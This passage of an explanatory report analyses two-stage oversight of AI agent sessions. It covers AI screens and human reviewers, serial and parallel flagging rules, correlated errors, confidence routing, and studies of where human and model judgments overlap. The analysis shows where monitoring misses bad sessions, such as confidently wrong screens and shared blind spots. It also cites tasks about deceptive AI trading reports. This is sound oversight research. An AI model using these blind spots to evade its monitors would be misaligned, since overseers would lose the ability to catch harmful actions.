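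Many teams can't choose a threshold freely because they have a fixed number of reviewers, so the number of sessions they can review determines it. The engineer should read sessions in order of score, starting with the most suspicious, until the review time runs out. Sah and Stiglitz likewise note that, for organisations that can fund only a fixed number of projects, picking the best ones is roughly the same as setting a cut-off that lets that many through.

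If nobody sorts the queue, setting the threshold too low for the available review hours reduces the number of bad sessions caught. With time for 585 reviews, an engineer who reads the top 585 sessions catches 72 bad ones. A lower threshold that flags 1,085 sessions makes the screen more sensitive, but if the engineer reads 585 of them in no particular order, the expected catch is only 41.

The best threshold also depends on the rule. Sah and Stiglitz show that evaluators in a polyarchy should be stricter than those in a hierarchy, because a single approval in a polyarchy is final. Under the serial rule for detecting bad outputs, a single decision to clear an output is final, so each judge should flag on weaker evidence than under the parallel rule, which is another argument for a sensitive screen.

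The same result shows that comparing the rules with the judges' thresholds held fixed can mislead. In one of Sah and Stiglitz's examples, with equal stakes and evenly spread errors, the hierarchy does better when most projects are good, provided that both systems use their best thresholds. With fixed thresholds, a larger share of good projects favours the polyarchy. In oversight, two judges who flag only on strong evidence under the parallel rule can therefore make fewer serious mistakes than two who flag readily under the serial rule, even when bad outputs are rare. If neither judge ever flags a good output, requiring a second flag removes no false alarms, while acting on either flag gives another chance to catch a bad output. However, a human would have to review almost every output, and the example leaves out the cost of evaluation.

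Fanshawe and colleagues describe methods that search for the best thresholds for a sequence of tests. To use them, the team must know how the second judge performs both on its own and on the outputs that the first judge flagged.

### Believe the extreme

Some sessions score so badly on the screen that sending them to the engineer is a waste of money, or even a risk, since the engineer might wrongly clear them. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set out this idea for doctors, who should neither test nor treat below a "testing" threshold and should treat without testing above a "test-treatment" threshold.

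Both thresholds follow from the costs. Suppose a miss costs $2,000, a false alarm $100 and a review $10. Reading a session is better than ignoring it if its chance of being bad is above about 0.75%. Above about 18%, flagging it without review is better still, because the expected loss from the engineer's misses is greater than what the review would save by avoiding false alarms.

This is the "believe the extreme" rule. With the same bell curves, its results differ considerably from those of the serial rule:

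| | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Reviews | Total cost of misses, false alarms and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 76 | 20 | 1,085 | $60,800 |
| Believe the extreme | 89 | 76 | about 820 | $38,800 |

The rule catches more bad sessions with fewer reviews because the engineer can no longer clear the most suspicious ones. About 60 of its 76 false alarms are sessions that the screen flagged outright, and nobody corrects those. The gain therefore depends on the highest scores being reliable. If the screen sometimes gives very high scores to harmless sessions, as when an unusual but authorised command looks like an attack, the results will be worse than those calculated from the bell curves.

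*Accuracy and cost comparison in medical testing using sequential testing strategies* (Ahmed, Mcclish and Schubert, 2011) compared the three rules for tests with normally distributed results. At its best thresholds, the "believe the extreme" rule was never less accurate than the serial or parallel rule, and it sent the fewest people for a second test. The accuracy result makes sense because the other two rules are special cases of this one. It becomes the serial rule when the upper threshold is so high that the first test can never give a final positive on its own, and the parallel rule when the lower threshold is so low that the first test never clears anyone.

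Confidence-based routing has the same structure but often uses the wrong thresholds. A team might accept the AI's verdict, harmful or harmless, whenever its confidence is at least 90%. In the coding example, the engineer would then read only about 165 sessions, and the system would miss 37 of the 100 bad ones. The AI would clear 26 of those 37 without human review, because a session with a 9% chance of harm still meets the 90% threshold for harmless. At $2,000 a miss, any session with more than a 0.75% chance of harm deserves a review. So when misses are expensive, the team should require much higher confidence to clear an output than to flag it.

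### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets an approval rule of this kind for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the technology is especially likely to be used, if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The requirement does not apply yet. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, an amendment moved the start date for high-risk biometric systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

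Letting either checker reject a match is the parallel rule for catching wrong matches. Suppose each checker rejects 80% of wrong matches and 2% of correct ones, and that they err independently. One checker lets 20% of the wrong matches through, while two let through only 4% but reject almost 4% of the correct ones. If 10% of the system's matches are wrong, the second checker is worthwhile, leaving salaries aside, when acting on a wrong match does slightly more harm than losing a correct one. If only 1% are wrong, it has to do about 12 times as much harm, which may still be the case when the action is an arrest. But two people who compare the same blurred photograph are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which makes the second checker less useful.

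### Errors in benefit payments

SNAP, the American food assistance programme, shows what happens when the screen can't see some kinds of mistake at all. From October 2027, states that pay the wrong amount too often will have to cover part of the cost of the benefits. The limit is an error rate of 6%, measured in dollars overpaid or underpaid. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways for states to check cases before they pay:

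- In AI-based review, staff check only the discrepancies that an AI model flags, which is the serial rule.
- In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and staff search the riskiest ones without AI flags.
- In combined review, staff check the AI's flags first and then search unflagged cases in order of risk.

The records came from real audits, but the AI's performance is assumed. In the main simulation, the AI flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file, such as a mistyped wage, and 80% of its flags are correct. Staff then fix 80% of the real errors they check. The serial process therefore fixes at most 64% of the errors that leave a trace and none of the errors that don't, such as missing income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

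Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the limit, AI-based review brought 19 below it, risk-based review 25 and combined review 26. In California, AI-based review reached the target quickly, while risk-based review needed about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of AI flags to check while the error rate was still above the limit, which would leave the state liable for hundreds of millions of dollars. Where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much. AI-based review was the cheapest in some states, including Delaware and Arizona.

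Searching unflagged benefit cases is worthwhile, unlike reading unflagged sessions in the coding example, because the screen leaves more mistakes behind. Only about one in 1,800 unflagged coding sessions is bad. Unflagged benefit cases still contain all the errors that the AI can't detect, and the risk model helps staff find them. Mistakes are also expensive for a state near the limit, where a few more errors can raise its costs from almost nothing to 5% of all its benefit spending. A single cost per miss doesn't capture that jump, so the state has to compare total error rates.

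Combined review failed only in the District of Columbia, where it removed 55% of the error dollars and needed to remove about 57%. It fell short partly because staff who had checked a flag did not search the rest of that case. A variant in which they did search the rest brought all 27 jurisdictions below the limit but usually cost more.

The results for AI-based review depend heavily on which errors the AI can detect. Under narrower and broader assumptions about this, AI-based review brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below the limit, while combined review brought between 25 and 27. A state that doesn't yet know what its screen misses therefore has good reason to keep some staff time for unflagged cases.

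## What changes when screen and reviewer fail on the same outputs?

If the screen and the engineer make errors independently, the serial rule in the coding example produces 20 false alarms a week. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 198, depending on how often the engineer would also flag the good sessions that the screen flags. Both may flag a strange but authorised command, and both may miss a data leak spread over many small, ordinary-looking steps.

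### Adding the overlap to the formulas

Epidemiologists allow for this overlap with two covariances, one for each kind of output:

covariance on bad outputs (B) = share of bad outputs that both judges flag − Se₁ × Se₂

covariance on good outputs (G) = share of good outputs that both judges flag − (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

Each covariance is the difference between what happens and what independence predicts. It is positive if the judges make the same mistakes more often than chance would produce, and negative if they do so less often. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of infected sheep, give the corrected formulas:

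| | Net sensitivity | Net specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Serial rule | Se₁ × Se₂ + B | 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) − G |
| Parallel rule | 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) − B | Sp₁ × Sp₂ + G |

Fanshawe and colleagues trace this approach to a 1985 paper by the statistician P. M. Vacek.

Anyone with a set of outputs whose true status is known can calculate both covariances by counting. epiR's *Sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests interpreted in series or parallel*, a help page for a statistics package, uses two tests for a viral disease of salmon. Of 176 infected fish, 76.1% tested positive on both. The tests' separate sensitivities were 78.4% and 92.6%, so the expected figure would be 72.6% if the tests were independent. The difference, B, is 0.035. None of the 574 healthy fish tested positive on both, and G is −0.001. These two tests tended to miss the same infected fish but did not share false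 alarms, so one covariance can't be used in place of the other.

The covariances have limits, because two judges can't share more mistakes than the more careful of them makes. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, give the limits as

−(1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) ≤ B ≤ min(Se₁, Se₂) − Se₁ × Se₂

and the same for G, with specificities in place of sensitivities. (The lower limit applies when the two sensitivities add up to at least 100%, as they do for any reasonably good pair.) In the coding example, B must lie between −0.01 and 0.04, and G between −0.002 and 0.018. These are the earlier limits on catches and false alarms in another form.

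Covariances are awkward to compare between one pair of judges and another, so researchers often convert them to a correlation, the phi coefficient. For bad outputs it is

error correlation = B / √(Se₁(1 − Se₁) × Se₂(1 − Se₂))

and for good outputs it is the same with G and the specificities. The *error correlation* is 0 when the judges err independently and 1 only when they make exactly the same mistakes. Judges who err at different rates can't reach 1. The screen wrongly flags 990 good sessions and the engineer would wrongly flag only 198, so their correlation on good sessions can't exceed 0.43. On bad sessions it can't exceed 0.46. A correlation of 0.25 sounds mild, but for this pair it is more than halfway to complete overlap.

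### Shared misses help the serial rule

The serial rule clears fewer bad sessions when the screen and the engineer miss the same ones, because a miss by either is enough to clear a session. If the screen misses 5 bad sessions and the engineer misses 20, the rule clears 25 when those misses are all different, but only 20 when the screen's 5 are among the engineer's.

Under the parallel rule, every miss is a shared miss, so more overlap means more of them. For false alarms the effects are reversed:

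| | Serial rule | Parallel rule |
|---|---|---|
| Judges share misses | Net sensitivity rises | Net sensitivity falls |
| Judges share false alarms | Net specificity falls | Net specificity rises |

*Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Gardner, Stryhn and colleagues, 2000) highlights two harmful combinations: shared misses under the parallel rule and shared false alarms under the serial rule. Each removes part of the benefit for which an organisation chose its rule, though overlap also reduces total false alarms under the parallel rule and total misses under the serial rule.

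When a positive on any test counts, dependence between the tests can raise net specificity substantially. The epiR page also has an example of this, with three blood tests for a *Brucella* infection in dogs. Net specificity is 74% if the tests are assumed to be independent, but 87% when their dependence is included, because the tests often raise a false alarm about the same dog.

In the best possible pair for serial review, the two checks would share all their misses and none of their false alarms. In the coding example, such a pair would catch 80 bad sessions with no false alarms. The salmon tests come fairly close to this pattern.

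### The running example with overlapping errors

The table uses the same error correlation for good and bad sessions. The value of 0.25 is only illustrative, and the next section covers measured values for people and AI models.

| Error correlation | Serial: bad sessions caught | Serial: false alarms | Serial: share of flags correct | Serial: overall accuracy | Parallel: bad sessions caught | Parallel: false alarms |
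|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 20 | 79% | 99.56% | 99 | 1,168 |
| 0.1 | 77 | 61 | 56% | 99.15% | 98 | 1,127 |
| 0.25 | 78 | 124 | 39% | 98.54% | 97 | 1,064 |
| 0.4 | 79 | 186 | 30% | 97.93% | 96 | 1,002 |

At a correlation of 0.25, the serial rule catches two more bad sessions than it would if the screen's and reviewer's errors were independent, but it raises six times as many false alarms. The effects are so unequal because the screen misses few bad sessions, which leaves few that both could miss, while good sessions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. With independent errors, the screen and reviewer would both wrongly flag the same 0.2% of good sessions. The correlation adds about one percentage point, or 104 more false alarms a week.

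Once the correlation passes about 0.14, fewer than half of the sessions that both judges flag are bad, and accuracy drops below the 99% achieved by flagging nothing. Even at a correlation of 0.25, acting on the double flags is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than 1.6 false alarms, and almost any company would say it does. But at the earlier price of $100 each, the extra 104 false alarms cost about as much as all of the engineer's reading time.

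Correlated errors hardly change the choice between the rules. The switching points are about 45 and 51 false alarms per miss when errors are independent, and 41 and 51 when the correlation is 0.25.

Overlap also changes how good the reviewer appears to be. As Pokharel and colleagues explain, positive dependence makes the second test more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first, and less sensitive among those who tested negative. The coding example shows the same thing for both kinds of error:

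| Engineer's performance at a correlation of 0.25 | All sessions | Flagged by the screen | Not flagged by the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad sessions caught | 80% | 82% | 36% |
| Share of good sessions wrongly flagged | 2% | 12.5% | 0.8% |

Suppose the company tested the engineer on a random sample of sessions and found a specificity of 98%. In the queue, the specificity would be 87.5%, even if the engineer read every log with the same care, because the screen selects the good sessions that a person is most likely to mistake for bad ones. The engineer's flag would therefore multiply the odds that a session is bad by 6.6 instead of 40.

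The last column shows that under the parallel rule, the engineer would catch about 2 of the 5 bad sessions that the screen misses, instead of 4, but would still have to read all 8,915 unflagged sessions. The reading cost per extra catch rises from about $22,000 to $49,000.

### What happens with real tests

Fanshawe and colleagues report results for 1,309 patients with bowel symptoms who took the same stool test twice. The test detects traces of blood, and a positive result leads to a colonoscopy. Ten of the patients had colorectal cancer. The first test found nine of the ten and was wrongly positive for 129 of the other 1,299 patients. The second found eight and was wrongly positive for 111.

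Fanshawe and colleagues used the first test's accuracy to predict how the parallel rule would perform if the two tests were independent. The serial predictions below use the same table and both tests' separate results.

| | Predicted with independent errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel rule: sensitivity | 99% | 90% |
| Parallel rule: specificity | 81% | 86% |
| Serial rule: false positives | 11 | 63 |
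| Serial rule: share of double positives with cancer | about 40% | 11% |

All of these differences are in the direction the theory predicts for shared errors. But the evidence on sensitivity is very weak. It rests on one patient whose cancer both tests missed, and the 95% confidence interval around the observed 90% runs from 60% to 98%. The evidence on false positives is much stronger because it comes from 1,299 people, among whom the two tests' errors had a correlation of 0.48. If someone had guessed a correlation of 0.5 in advance, the formula would have predicted a specificity of 85.6% for the parallel rule, compared with the 86.4% observed.

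Repeating one test is an extreme case, like sending a log to the same AI model twice. Someone who bleeds for a harmless reason will probably bleed both times. Among patients without cancer, a second positive result was almost six times as common as it would be if the results were independent, so it was much weaker evidence of cancer than a doctor who trusted the formula would think.

Different tests can also fail on the same cases. In *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests*, Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues (1994) studied two blood tests for the same thyroid hormone, one measuring all of it and the other only the part not bound to proteins. They tested 112 patients with an underactive thyroid and 441 healthy people. Under the serial rule, sensitivity would have been 52% if the tests' errors were independent, but it was 62%. If one person in 82 has the disease, independence would also mean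 that 73.5% of people with two positive results are ill. The figure calculated from the actual results was 35%, with a wide margin of error (23% to 62%).

That drop surprised Chiecchio and colleagues, because the two hormone levels were only weakly correlated (0.28) in healthy people. They had expected the gain in sensitivity to matter more. Even a model that included this correlation predicted 51%. Their explanation is that the average correlation did not describe the healthy people with unusual hormone levels, who produce the false positives. An oversight team could make the same mistake by measuring the correlation between the screen's suspicion scores and an engineer's across all good sessions. Most good sessions are unremarkable, so the overall correlation may not describe the few that look bad, which are the ones that produce false positives.

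Tests that work in entirely different ways are more likely to err independently, but they may still share errors. Mathevon and colleagues tested 1,197 sheep for a bowel infection, using two blood tests for antibodies and one stool test for the bacterium's DNA. A model that allowed the antibody and DNA tests to share errors fitted the data better than one that treated their errors as independent, as researchers had often assumed. The evidence for shared errors was clear only for false positives.

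### Why separately built judges make the same mistakes

The screen and the engineer can make errors on the same outputs just because some outputs are harder to judge than others, even if the two don't communicate or have anything in common.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 bad sessions are well hidden. The screen catches all 80 plain ones but only 15 of the hidden ones. The engineer would catch 90% of the plain sessions and 40% of the hidden ones. The overall sensitivities are still 95% for the screen and 80% for the engineer. Their errors are independent within each group, yet both would flag 78 sessions (72 plain and 6 hidden) and both would miss 3. If their errors were independent across all 100 sessions, both would flag 76 and both would miss 1.

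For two such groups, the covariance is

B = share hidden × share plain × (difference in screen's sensitivity) × (difference in engineer's sensitivity)

or 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.02. If either judge finds both groups equally easy, one of the differences is zero and so is the covariance. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) finds that the covariance is largest when a yes-or-no trait of this kind strongly affects both tests.

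False alarms work the same way. Suppose 990 of the 9,900 good sessions look suspicious. The screen flags 82% of these and 2% of the rest, and the engineer would flag 11% of them and 1% of the rest. Their overall specificities are still 90% and 98%, but the serial rule now raises about 91 false alarms instead of 20.

In medicine the hidden trait is often the severity of the disease. Dendukuri and Joseph give the example of a parasite detected under a microscope. A severe infection puts more parasites in the sample, which makes them easier to see. If severity also makes a second test more sensitive, the two tests will tend to find the same patients and miss the same ones.

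Software engineers worked out the general theory while studying *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the majority's answer counts. The method was supposed to work because separate teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that is unlikely. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on it. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

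probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. So when inputs differ in difficulty, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never meet.

When failures are rare, a small variation in difficulty between inputs can make two programs fail together much more often. If programs fail on 1% of inputs and all inputs are equally difficult, two programs fail together on one input in 10,000. If instead a tenth of the inputs each cause 10% of programs to fail and the rest cause no failures, the average failure rate is still 1%, but two programs fail together on one input in 1,000.

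### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

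Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 71 cases, and two programs from the University of California failed on all of them too.

Their counts also show how much a second version helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a pair failed together on 13, so a second version reduced failures about fiftyfold. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed together on fewer than one case in a million, a reduction of almost two thousandfold.

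The shared faults were subtler than the individual ones. One student used the wrong index for an array, while more than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offer one possible explanation: ordinary testing removes careless, individual mistakes and leaves those that many people make. If the same is true of AI oversight, improving the screen and training the engineers could raise the correlation between their remaining errors even while both make fewer of them.

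The experiment had limits. The programmers were students, most with less than a year of work experience, and the longest program was 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications, and that it did not show N-version programming to be useless. Supporters of the method still criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson later responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the subject is topical again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program.

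Most oversight teams will never have close to a million test cases. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can establish that they are independent, and that informal arguments are too weak to replace one. The coding company has the same difficulty showing that its two judges' misses are independent. It should expect both judges to miss one bad session a week if the misses are independent, and three if their correlation is 0.25. The company can't observe the actual number, because nobody flags the sessions that both judges miss. A later section describes how to estimate it.

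### Choosing judges that fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee's model describes two programmers drawn from the same population. A language model and a security engineer are not much like that, and what is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, each with its own difficulty for every input. The formula becomes

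probability that both fail = average of θ₁ × average of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method are mostly easy for the other. Two programs, one from each method, then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller also show that when teams make different design decisions, their programs are likely to behave differently, which is a reason to impose those differences deliberately.

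Böttcher and colleagues mention a pair of medical tests that may behave this way. A PCR test detects the Covid virus during an infection, while antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the PCR test is probably negative again. The parallel rule would work very well for finding anyone who has ever been infected, but the serial rule would miss most of them because few people test positive on both at once.

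In the coding example, diversity carries little of that risk, because even in the worst pattern the serial rule catches only one fewer bad session than it would under independence. False alarms, meanwhile, could fall from 124 to 20 or fewer. So when the company chooses a screen, it should check which good sessions each candidate wrongly flags, as well as how many. A screen that uses different evidence from the engineer, such as network traffic instead of the written log, is more likely to make mistakes on different sessions. One trained on the engineers' past verdicts is likely to learn their mistakes.

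A screen that makes different errors from the engineer may still not be worth using if it is much weaker. Suppose the errors of the company's current screen have a correlation of 0.25 with the engineer's, and the company can switch to a screen that errs independently but has a specificity of 85% instead of 90%. The engineer would read 495 more sessions a week, at a cost of $4,950. The pair's false alarms would fall from 124 to 30, saving about $9,400. But the pair would catch two fewer bad sessions, so the switch saves money only if a miss costs less than about $2,000.

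## How much do the errors of AI models and human reviewers overlap?

The error correlation of 0.25 in the coding example was only an illustration. Several research teams have measured the overlap by giving people and language models the same items to judge and counting how often both were wrong. It depends on the task, the skill of the people, and most of all whether they see the model's answer before giving their own.

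### People and models judging separately

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items ask whether an AI assistant is lying, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an agent is behaving suspiciously. Others test facts, reasoning or cultural knowledge. The 416 raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Three raters judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. The results for these raters and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 were:

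| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People and the model were about equally accurate (62.5% and 65.3%), but were often right on different items. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 78% of the time. Their errors still overlapped more than independent errors would, with both wrong on 22% of items rather than 13%. On the items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, the error correlation was 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. People therefore complemented Sonnet better than Gemini did. They corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

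These correlations can't be applied directly to the coding example, because the screen and the engineer err at such different rates that their correlation on good sessions can't exceed 0.43. The judges in this study erred about equally often, so their correlation could have reached about 0.95. A fairer comparison uses a scale from 0% for independent errors to 100% for complete overlap, which puts people and a model at about 43% and two models at 63%. At 43%, the serial rule in the coding example would raise about 97 false alarms a week, compared with 20 if the errors were independent. If a second model as accurate as the engineer replaced the engineer, the overlap would be 63% and the rule would raise about 132. This conversion is rough, because the study's correlations combine misses with false alarms and easy datasets with hard ones.

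The overlap also varied widely between tasks. The accuracy figures for each dataset imply a correlation between people and Sonnet of about 0.57 on the household robot's tasks, 0.41 on lie detection and only 0.13 on suspicious agents, though the last dataset has just 106 items. A company can't assume that a figure measured on one kind of output applies to another.

### Which errors can people correct?

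The 12.7% of items on which people were right and the model was wrong include outputs that the model wrongly flagged and outputs that it missed. The serial rule lets people correct only the wrong flags.

Shi and colleagues break down the disagreements for two tasks in enough detail to show the difference. In one, an AI trading agent receives insider tips and later reports to its manager, and the judge decides whether the report is deceptive. In the other, the judge decides whether a household robot should refuse a task as unsafe. The table compares each rule with acting on the model's flags alone.

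| Task and model | Serial: false alarms removed | Serial: catches lost | Parallel: catches added | Parallel: false alarms added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading reports, Sonnet | 31 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trading reports, Gemini | 21 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Robot tasks, Sonnet | 1 | 2 | 48 | 15 |
| Robot tasks, Gemini | 13 | 8 | 20 | 14 |

On the trading reports, the models flagged too much and people corrected them, which is the reviewer's job under the serial rule. On the robot tasks, Sonnet's correctable errors were almost all misses. Having people check the tasks it flagged would remove one false alarm and lose two catches, while having them check the tasks it cleared would add 48 catches. So before choosing the serial rule, a team should check that its screen errs mainly by flagging too much. A lower threshold might make Sonnet err that way, but only if its scores separate the unsafe tasks it accepted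 from the safe ones.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 Prolific raters with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about long texts, science, facts and deception. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, which left less for people to correct than in the later study. This was because the raters were much less accurate than the model (49.9% against 68.9%), not because their errors overlapped more with the model's. The figures imply an error correlation of about 0.3, lower than in the later study, but a weak reviewer can correct few errors even when its own errors are fairly independent.

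Both studies used members of the public, and a security engineer would presumably correct more errors. But Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a trial model scored below 70%, so that people would have something to correct. They rejected a test of spotting hidden backdoors in code because the model was already right 95.8% of the time, which left at most 4.2% of the items for people to correct.

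### Replacing the reviewer with a second model

A model costs far less than an engineer, so the overlap between models' errors matters to any company considering a second model as the reviewer. Three studies from 2026 measured this overlap in models that judge other models' work.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The average error correlation between two models was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

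effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

After adjusting for the correlation between their errors, nine AI judges are worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The same adjustment gives 1.25 votes for two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.60, and 1.42 votes for a model and a person whose errors have a correlation of 0.41.

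The answer key in Kohli's study was the majority view of 100 people, so a tendency that all the models share counts as an error even when the question is debatable. In about half of the cases where every model was wrong, the models reported a contradiction that most people didn't see. But general difficulty explains little of the overlap, because most of the panel's shortfall remained after Kohli adjusted for how much the 100 people disagreed about each item.

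Better models don't necessarily err more independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers (0.42) as between Google's own models (0.40).

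The same study has a more encouraging result for two-stage review. The average error correlation between a leading model and a small, freely downloadable one was only 0.07. Their difference in accuracy limits the possible correlation to around 0.5, but the observed figure was far lower, so the two kinds of model did fail on different items. However, the small models were right only about 66% of the time, and a vote among the three leading models alone was more accurate than a vote among a mixed panel of eleven (93.3% versus 91.5%).

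A cheap first judge can also repeat the errors of an expensive one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, with language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much. When the decision model Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had erred independently. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to make different errors.

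In a simulated two-stage system, the cheap model kept the verdicts it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. Even with the best thresholds, chosen using the correct answers, this system was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. More expensive second-stage models did no better. The system mainly saves money. Some of the shared errors may be differences in grading convention, because on most graded tasks nearly all the models gave lower marks than the human raters.

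In medicine, too, a model's errors tend to differ more from people's errors than from other models' errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison by Zöller and colleagues that found this pattern among physicians and models on 2,133 written cases. It also cites evidence that breast lesions radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI too.

### Can routing exploit the difference?

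If people and models fail on different items, a system could in theory send each item to whichever is more likely to be right. Three studies measured the gains from the usual method, confidence-based routing.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Checking facts | Mixed questions | Mostly safety-related |
| People alone (most common answer) | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
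| Model alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Gain from routing | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | None on average |

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest success. A model searched the web to check the accuracy of 1,918 single sentences written by Google's Gemini. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. Where confidence was 62% or lower, a human verdict replaced the model's. On these 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

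When the raters could also see the web evidence the model had found, their majority verdicts on those 280 sentences were right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that improvement, because the raters with evidence took part later and many could have done the task before. In an even later round, routing to unassisted raters reached 90.3%. Jain and colleagues also picked the 62% threshold because it did well on these sentences, so a new set would probably show a slightly smaller gain.

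In Xu and colleagues' study, the best routing method raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in that study. The best methods kept the model's answer on at least 93% of items. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human group. On average, the best router for each combination scored 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model. When they pooled all test items, however, some routers beat the model by about one point, while perfect routing would have beaten it by 12 or 13.

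Routing helps only if people do better than the model on the items where its confidence is low. Jain's raters did, by almost 11 points, because they could look facts up and the model's low confidence was a good predictor of its errors. Xu's raters were right on 28% of the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, compared with 38% for the model. Many of these items were hard for both the raters and the model. One of the datasets, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of expert-level academic questions, and lay raters got 12.5% of them right.

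The quality of the confidence score matters just as much. One common measure is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. In Shi and colleagues' study, it was 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, it was about 50%, so the score was useless for choosing which items a person should review. Even a perfectly calibrated score can have this problem. If a model gives every item a confidence of 65% and is right 65% of the time, its score is perfectly calibrated but can't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

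Shi and colleagues' routers did worst on the tasks closest to oversight. On the datasets about deception and unsafe actions, three of their routing methods missed the same 59% of the corrections that people could have made, compared with only 3% or 4% on the other datasets. In 39 of the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, so a router that relied on Sonnet's consistency never passed those tasks to people.

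Serial review has an advantage here, because a person checks even the screen's most confident flags. But serial review, like a router, lets through errors that the screen confidently misses.

### What changes when reviewers see the model's answer

All the overlap figures so far describe people who worked alone. In practice, a reviewer often sees the model's verdict and its reasons. People may then accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

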